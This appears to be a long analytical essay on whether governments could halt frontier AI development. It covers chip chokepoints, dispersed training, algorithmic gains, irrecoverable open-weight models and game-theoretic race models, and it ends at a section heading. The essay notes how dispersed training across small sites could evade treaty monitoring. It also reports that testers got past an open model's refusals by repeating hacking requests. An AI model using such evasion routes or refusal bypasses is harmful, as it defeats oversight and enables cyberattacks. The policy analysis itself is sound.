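Memory may be the first chokepoint to weaken. The Chinese company CXMT had 9% of the market for ordinary memory (DRAM) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7% three months earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). HBM is harder to make, and analysts at Counterpoint Research think CXMT's share could fall as its Korean rivals start delivering a new generation of HBM. But Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that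 CXMT plans a second factory in Beijing and might use money from its stock market listing to expand into HBM. Because of the memory shortage, Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to buy from CXMT.

For now, these developments limit what the West alone could do to China. They matter less to a joint halt, because China's government could close its own factories. They also set a rough deadline for any plan that relies on ASML, perhaps the early 2030s, after which the Netherlands may no longer be able to block the most advanced chips on its own.

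### Training spread over many sites

A company could train a model across many smaller data centres instead of in one enormous one. Google used several data centres to train its first Gemini Ultra model, released in 2024. Companies normally put the chips in a training run close together because they have to exchange results constantly. But researchers have found methods that let distant groups of chips work for long periods between exchanges. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 with computers on three continents.

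INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the example run. Completing the example run in 90 days on clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that would escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty, would require 10,000 sites, even if no time were lost in communication. Keeping that many sites hidden would take an extraordinary conspiracy. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for new models, would need only about 320 chips, or 20 such sites.

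The treaty would make dispersed training illegal by counting all chips networked to work on the same task as one cluster, but inspectors would struggle to find chips spread across 20 rooms. Dispersed training is therefore a poor way to continue the frontier race in secret, but a plausible way to exceed a very low limit.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If a run needs *N* chips today and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the same capability will need *N* / *gᵗ* chips after *t* years. For the example run, again lasting 90 days, that number depends greatly on *g*.

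| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency grows 3 times a year | Chips needed if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 53,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 160 |

After three years at the slower rate, the run would need about 6,000 chips and 8 megawatts, which a medium-sized data centre could supply. At the faster rate, it would need about 160 chips and 0.2 megawatts, roughly the power a supermarket uses. Inspectors might still find most of the larger clusters, but they would have little chance of finding every smaller one.

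Scher and colleagues use the slower rate, threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. That range is equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, well below tenfold, and would leave between 27,000 and 1,100 chips after three years.

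The true rate may now be higher. The study covers a period before AI systems did much of the AI research that Amodei credits for the recent acceleration, and it leaves out much of what companies have since gained from training models further after the initial run and from giving them longer to think. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the gains appear only at large scale, so people with small clusters have benefited much less than the average suggests. Without a good measurement for 2026, threefold a year is a reasonable starting estimate, though automated research might raise the rate to tenfold.

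Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. Another discovery of that size would cut the number of chips needed in the example from 160,000 to 22,000 with little warning.

MIRI's thresholds would become less effective in the same way. To keep the same control over capabilities, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and after three years it would be below a single H100. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is why their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. They think this restriction could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even so, officials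 would find it much harder to tell what a researcher is thinking about than to count chips.

The table probably exaggerates the erosion during a real halt. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so limiting compute should also slow algorithmic progress. The table also tracks a fixed capability, whereas a halt has to prevent more dangerous ones. If superintelligence needed 100 times as much compute as the example run, algorithms would need about four more years of threefold annual improvement, or two of tenfold, to bring it within reach of the same number of chips.

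The chip supply chain is strong evidence that governments could stop frontier training now, and weaker evidence that they could do so for decades. The example run would fit on 16 chips after just over eight years at threefold growth, or four years at tenfold growth. These controls also can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can already copy.

### Using the same chokepoints to protect supply

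Governments already use these chokepoints, but mostly to get more chips for themselves and leave fewer for their rivals. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains, and on 15 November 2026 it signed a new declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting "sensitive technologies" a shared endeavour and counts the means of producing AI hardware among them. The partners intend to cooperate on enforcing their rules and to set up working groups, one of which would promote AI adoption.

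Nothing in the declaration would slow AI down. VOA (2026) says it aims partly to prevent the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A coalition that wanted to halt AI would need much the same enforcement system, including lists of sensitive equipment, shared intelligence and customs officers who know what to look for. The declaration suggests that governments can build such a system, though The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026) points out that the declaration is non-binding.

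The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, are missing from the list of signatories. The Dutch attended the coalition's first summit but did not sign its founding declaration, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*. China also has leverage over the chain, because it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, The Standard reports, and chipmakers need some of them. No single government controls every link, but several could seriously damage the whole chain.

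US policy has changed even within one administration. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Eleven months later his Commerce Department was closing off Chinese access to chips abroad. The United States had the same ability to restrict the chips both times.

According to a commentary in Mint, a pause may be feasible in principle, but there is little hope of sustaining one while the United States and China fear falling behind each other. That is a forecast about what governments will want, which can't be tested by counting lithography machines. But the count does rule out governments' common excuse that there is nothing in the technology that they could control.

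Government policy affects how long this remains true. The Pax Silica partners want to make supply more secure by "reducing excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains". If they succeed, there will be more factories in more countries, and any later halt will need the consent of more governments.

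## What can no longer be recalled: released models, published methods and dependence

The AI models that people have already downloaded are the strongest evidence that part of AI development has passed a point of no return, because closing every chip factory in the world would not affect them. Pessimists can also point to published training methods and to the people and businesses that have come to rely on AI.

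### Why nobody can take back a published model

A model's weights are the parameters its developer set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so they can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard or switch a model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up these powers. People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private computers that nobody monitors.

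People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, often by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. The institute's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused their hacking tasks, but they got round this by repeating the request a few times.

Governments have more power over closed models. In about June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn because of security concerns, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. The withdrawal didn't last, as a newer version of Fable was available by September, but it shows that officials can take a frontier model off the market. They couldn't do the same to Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot unveiled a month later and then published.

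A government could still make an open model much less common. It could order websites to delete the model and forbid companies to run it, which would probably end most commercial use within its borders. These orders would have little effect on a criminal who already had a copy.

The hardware a large model needs is another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and just holding it in memory takes 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Serving the public takes far more. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A government that controlled the large data centres could therefore prevent mass use of K3, even though it couldn't delete every copy.

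This obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*.

### How far the open models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026) calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index that scores models of different ages on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

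Other estimates range from three to seven months, depending on the skill and the date.

| Estimate | Skill measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | About 3 months |

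The differences between the rows don't establish a trend, because the tests differ and the lag changes with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and fell a day further behind each day after that. The true lag is probably longer than these figures, because Raschka compared open models only with closed models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

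Even so, people can now download models that do serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the tasks, including coding, that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

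The same models can do harm. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Some hacking attempts with open models cost far less. In the UK institute's tests, one long attempt to hack a simulated company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

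These abilities are serious but far from superintelligence. The institute also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

### What outsiders know about training

Published methods are even harder to withdraw than published weights, because people can remember and improve on them. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. DeepSeek explained in January 2025 how it had trained R1 to reason by rewarding correct answers. Moonshot has disclosed many details of Kimi K3, including that it contains 896 specialised sub-networks and uses only 16 for any given request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot says its design changes let K3 turn extra compute and data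 into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor.

The leading American companies publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and compute. Outsiders still have to guess at these details. Epoch AI rates its estimate of the compute behind GPT-5 as "speculative", but is "confident" about gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released the same week. Even open-weight developers usually withhold their training data and much of their code. Somebody who downloads Kimi K3 can run and adapt it, but can't train it again from scratch with the file alone.

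Secrecy seems to give the leaders a lead of months, not years, since their rivals keep catching up. But some of those rivals train their models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation, and all of them can see which approaches have worked. If the leading companies stopped development, their rivals would lose some of this help. The short lag is therefore good evidence that other companies can match the frontier, but much weaker evidence that they could advance it as quickly by themselves.

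In an interview that Zvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of the systems or the techniques behind them leaking or being stolen. A company that plans to stop just short of danger might therefore have already created something it can't contain, which is a reason to stop earlier and to improve security first.

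### Whether people have become too dependent to stop

Some people argue that the soft point of no return, when people no longer want to turn AI off, has already passed. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o is a small example. Many users were upset when the model disappeared from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, some because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back. If a company can't retire one chatbot even with a newer one ready, it is hard to imagine a government switching off systems that banks and armies rely on.

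But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users' attachment to the model had delayed its withdrawal by only six months. OpenAI also had a replacement to offer both times, so the episode can't show how people would react to losing chatbots altogether.

Many businesses now use AI, though few depend on it heavily. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two thirds had not begun to extend it across the whole organisation. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model", an open-weight model from China, because it was fast, cheap and good enough. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, which quotes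 him, also describes organisations that could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint in late 2026, thinks mainstream businesses are still adopting AI slowly, and complains that his bank's chatbot can't sort out a transfer even though AI can solve famous problems in mathematics.

Investors are more committed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Rajan points out that using so much compute for training puts the laboratories under pressure to show more revenue soon.

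None of this would prevent a halt to the training of new models. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments could stop companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. A columnist in Semafor's *View* expects that existing capabilities could produce years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped now, provided companies built more data centres to run them. So people who depend on today's AI would lose little from a halt except the improvements they were expecting. Investors who have paid for the next generation would lose much more and would probably lobby against it.

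Customers' dependence could help slow the race, because training models and serving customers require the same chips. Many American politicians want to pause approvals for new data centres. Rajan argues that if computing power became scarce, investors would have to limit how much went into developing new models, since they would need the rest to earn money.

### The fear that a pause would last too long

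Some opponents of a pause fear that it would work too well. They would have no reason to worry about this if the race were unstoppable. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

In the post, wolajacy assumes that AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. Compute grows in the long run because chips steadily improve, as Moore's Law describes, and in the short run because investors pay for many more of them. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would be hard to win back, so wolajacy concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. Compute would then grow only through the slow improvement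 of chips.

Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as a frontier model uses today. If the same money buys twice as much compute every two years, a fixed budget would delay a developer by about 13 years rather than stop it permanently, since 100 is between six and seven doublings. The argument also leaves out better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency also kept tripling every year, the wait would fall to just over three years, though an AI winter would leave researchers with less money and compute to find such improvements.

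Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people will not forget it. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. An older essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is closer to wolajacy's view. It argues that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite ban in practice, and cites the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes as rules that may never be lifted.

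These writers disagree about how long a halt would last, but all of them assume one is possible, which is not evidence that it is. wolajacy's argument is more useful because it describes how a halt could happen without a treaty. If investors lost confidence, the companies would run short of money for larger training runs.

A crash in investment would do less to stop a government than a company, because a government could pay for its own programme from taxes. The existing data centres would also survive a crash, and somebody could buy them cheaply. The fragility of investment is therefore good evidence that the companies could be stopped, but weaker evidence that a halt would include the major powers.

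### What is past recall in December 2026

Nobody can now withdraw the general abilities that Claude Fable 5.1 had in September, because Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches them and its weights are public. Nor can anyone withdraw GLM-5.3's ability to turn security patches into attacks, or any training method that researchers have published. Companies can still recall Claude Fable 5.2 and the other leading closed models as long as nobody steals the weights, and they can still keep their unpublished methods secret. There is no superintelligent model to recall, because nobody has built one.

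Each new open release adds to what can no longer be recalled. If the closed laboratories stopped training today and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5.2 would probably be released within about three to seven months. A halt meant to keep today's most capable systems recallable would therefore also have to stop open-weight developers from publishing new weights above some level of capability, and it would have to take effect before such weights were published.

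## Models of the race: when stopping is a stable choice

A halt covering both open-weight developers in China and closed laboratories in California would last only if each side expected the other to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when each side would want to comply.

People who call the race unstoppable usually argue that each side would be worse off stopping, whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes one example, Hunter Ash, who writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The essay argues that Ash is using the wrong game to model the race.

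### Two games that look the same from outside

The game Ash has in mind is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces it to work in the 1950s at RAND, an American policy institute. Suppose building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and a country that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. If the rival holds back, the country ends up with 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, the country ends up with −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so both countries build and end up with −1, although each would have had 0 if neither had built.

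The alternative is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will join, and the rabbit if not. Two outcomes of this game are stable, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone.

In both games a country races if it expects its rival to race, so we can't tell which game the United States and China are in just from seeing them race. The games differ only in what each country would do if the other stopped, and the claim that the race is unstoppable rests on the assumption that each would keep racing. In an assurance game the race might still continue because the two sides mistrust each other, but they could make an agreement that both would want to keep.

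### A worked example

Suppose that two countries can each race to build superintelligence or stop. Each values winning the race at 10, losing it at −5, a joint stop at 6 and a catastrophe at −100. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do, because they hurry. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

A country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. A country that stops while its rival races can expect 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−100) = −14.5. If both race, each can expect 0.88 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5)) + 0.12 × (−100) = −9.8.

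| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6 | −14.5 |
| **Race** | −1 | −9.8 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival stops (6 for stopping against −1 for racing) or races (−9.8 for racing against −14.5 for stopping). A joint stop and a joint race are therefore both stable, and each country much prefers the joint stop.

A lower risk changes the game. If the risk from racing alone is *p*, a country that breaks a joint stop can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. It will keep to the stop as long as

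6 ≥ 10 − 110*p*, which means *p* ≥ 4/110, or about 3.6%.

Below a risk of 3.6%, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds a similar crossover in a simpler model, where both sides get a payoff of zero if they both stop. In that model, the crossover is at a risk of 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

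Elon Musk's estimate of about 20% and Dario Amodei's of 10–25% are well above 3.6%. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also expressed preferences much like those of a player in an assurance game. Asked about a pause that every competitor joined, he said, "I would prefer that" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. He has since argued for slowing AI development rather than halting it, so he may no longer prefer such a pause.

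### How much trust a joint stop needs

If a country is already in the worse of the two stable outcomes and stops alone, its expected result falls from −9.8 to −14.5. It should stop only if it is confident enough that its rival will stop too.

Let *t* be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 6*t* − 14.5(1 − *t*), and racing is worth −*t* − 9.8(1 − *t*). Stopping is better when *t* is above about 40%. The next table repeats this calculation for other levels of risk, keeping the risk when both sides race at 1.2 times the risk when only one does.

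| Risk if one side races | Risk if both race | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 4% | 4.8% | 94% |
| 5% | 6% | 80% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 20% | 24% | 10% |
| 30% | 36% | None |

Just above the threshold, a joint stop is stable in theory, but each country must be nearly certain that its rival will stop too. At 30%, a country should stop even if its rival races, because joining the race would add so much danger.

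The 3.6% calculation doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of a Chinese victory can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise the confidence a leader needs in the rival before stopping. At the original 10% risk, a leader who scored both defeat and catastrophe at −100 would need to be 87% confident that the rival would also stop. The best reply for people like Ash is to accept that a joint stop would be stable but doubt that either country will ever trust the other that much.

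### More competitors, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

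The results depend on how many teams there are, how much they mind losing to one another, and what they know. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
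| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. So does knowing their own and each other's capabilities, which the paper describes as a surprising result. A leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak may risk cutting them to catch up. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger. If the five teams without this knowledge minded losing only half as much, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%.

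There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut them. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than keeping it private if capability matters little and hostility between teams is low.

No team in this model can decline to build, so it can show how dangerous a race might become but not whether the competitors could call it off. The paper's warning about information also doesn't count against treaty inspections, since inspectors would mainly check whether anybody was racing. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

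### The case against racing on its own assumptions

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the same beliefs that racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

If China thought that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a motive to attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that made it if that country lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, endangering the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

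Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too.

Another of their examples is less reassuring. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, and would change its mind only if an agreement brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

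This argument is strong against anyone who expects a decisive advantage and wants to race for it. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did, because that person doesn't have to accept that winning would be so dangerous. Katzke and Futerman allow for this view and limit their argument to superintelligence.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

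Later models disagree partly because they offer the players different choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated programme. They accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it compares rates of development and can't show that a halt would fail. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), later work for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

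*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries that can choose to pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equally capable countries are fairly sure what building superintelligence will take, and the winner takes everything. By the paper's formulas, both race if they think catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be confident that racing would succeed.

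In another of the model's outcomes, the leading country is cautious enough to pause, but the trailing country sees an opportunity and races. A wide American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

In the paper's equations, two countries that both pause still develop superintelligence, but do so safely. Its "moratorium" is closer to a slow and careful race than to the lasting ban that Miotti wants. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. A third, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, so the two papers are not fully independent.

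The closest model to Amodei's September proposal is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two economists without such ties. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, where a firm's top speed is 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Disaster can occur only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and in the simplest version it then occurs at a constant rate *λ*.

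Keeping pace with safety is a stable choice if *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth in profits that both firms would get by racing together. Racing is stable until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, racing is the only stable choice when *λ* is below 0.5, both choices are stable between 0.5 and 1, and racing is no longer stable above 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.8, those limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, even though it also makes racing less dangerous.

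These firms care only about their own profits, so the result doesn't depend on anyone acting out of conscience. But it assumes that firms know the point at which AI development becomes unsafe and face no risk before it. Geoffrey Irving, who thinks basic questions about AI safety remain open, would probably not accept that assumption.

### What China says and does about racing

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about his essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he also called for open and inclusive development. The phrase "Cold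 War playbook", which Alberto attributed to Xi Jinping, came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation would look like if the United States kept protecting its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, as Amodei proposes.

In the worked example, suppose a joint stop that preserved an American lead were worth −3 to China instead of 6. Racing alone would still be worth −1, so China would break the agreement even at a 10% risk. China's refusal of this offer is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse one on equal terms.

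China's actions look like those of a country in a race. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Bloomberg, says that Beijing backs faster AI development by companies such as Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and is not inclined to accept outside limits. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

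Officials in Beijing are also worried about AI, though not always about the same dangers as Amodei. China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, and Vesti.bg lists his concerns as political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and later in September he and Trump agreed to hold talks on the subject. The outcome in the models depends on how likely Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is and how much worse than defeat they think it would be, but their public statements give little indication of either.

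### How well each side could check on the other

Katzke and Futerman point out that verification need not be perfect. Return to the example with a 10% risk, where a country needs 40% confidence in its rival. Suppose that it starts with only 30%, and that inspectors would catch a secret project 80% of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence should rise to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%,

which is plenty. At a 4% risk it would need 94% confidence, and inspectors would have to catch about 97% of secret projects. Governments that are only mildly worried therefore need far better inspections than governments that are frightened.

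Arms control is rare largely because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets, according to research that Katzke and Futerman summarise. Treaties work best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they argue that a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

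The argument about size is sound for now, as the chip supply chain shows. The argument about separation is weaker, because the chips that train a frontier model can also serve customers, and the models that customers use also help with AI research. Satellite images can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model, serving customers or helping with AI research.

Inspectors would also need to work quickly. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest systems for a fixed time before release. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside American companies would help shorten the delay, and a treaty would need something similar in both countries.

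*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same authors, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. Under that assumption, slow detection can make an endless race stable, and if trust is low enough, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each firm may prefer to stop second.

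### What the models leave out

Every payoff in the worked example is an assumption. If catastrophe had a payoff of −20 instead of −100, the critical risk would rise from 3.6% to 13%, and the original 10% risk would produce a prisoner's dilemma. The example therefore can't prove that the real race is an assurance game, but it does show that anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma needs evidence about how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory.

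Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that governments are taking catastrophe more seriously. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on frontier risks. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American part of that trend had reversed before they wrote.

Two-player models also leave out other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. If a country were 90% confident that each of ten others had stopped, and those chances were independent, it would be only 35% confident that all ten had. That is too low to justify stopping, even in the example with a 10% risk. But few of those programmes could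 afford a frontier training run, so a treaty might need to bind only a handful of them.

People may also race for reasons that payoff models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the unsafe choices. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and the volunteers' own early choices all contributed. Each volunteer's unsafe choices endangered only that volunteer, so the experiment only loosely matches a race in which a catastrophe would strike both sides.

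Finally, countries and companies do not decide as a single person would. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president has to think about the next election, which may reward a choice that harms the country in the long run. A leader's personal stakes can differ from the country's even more. One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* observes that getting superintelligence soon might determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. An elderly leader who believed that might accept a risk that most younger citizens would refuse.

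## The pauses and delays of 2026 as test cases

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work on frontier models more than once in 2026, while competing with each other for customers and staff. These interruptions show that competition does not force every company to go as fast as it can at all times. Whether companies could also stop for longer, or together, depends on what they stopped, for how long, and who outside the companies could check.

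### OpenAI in August

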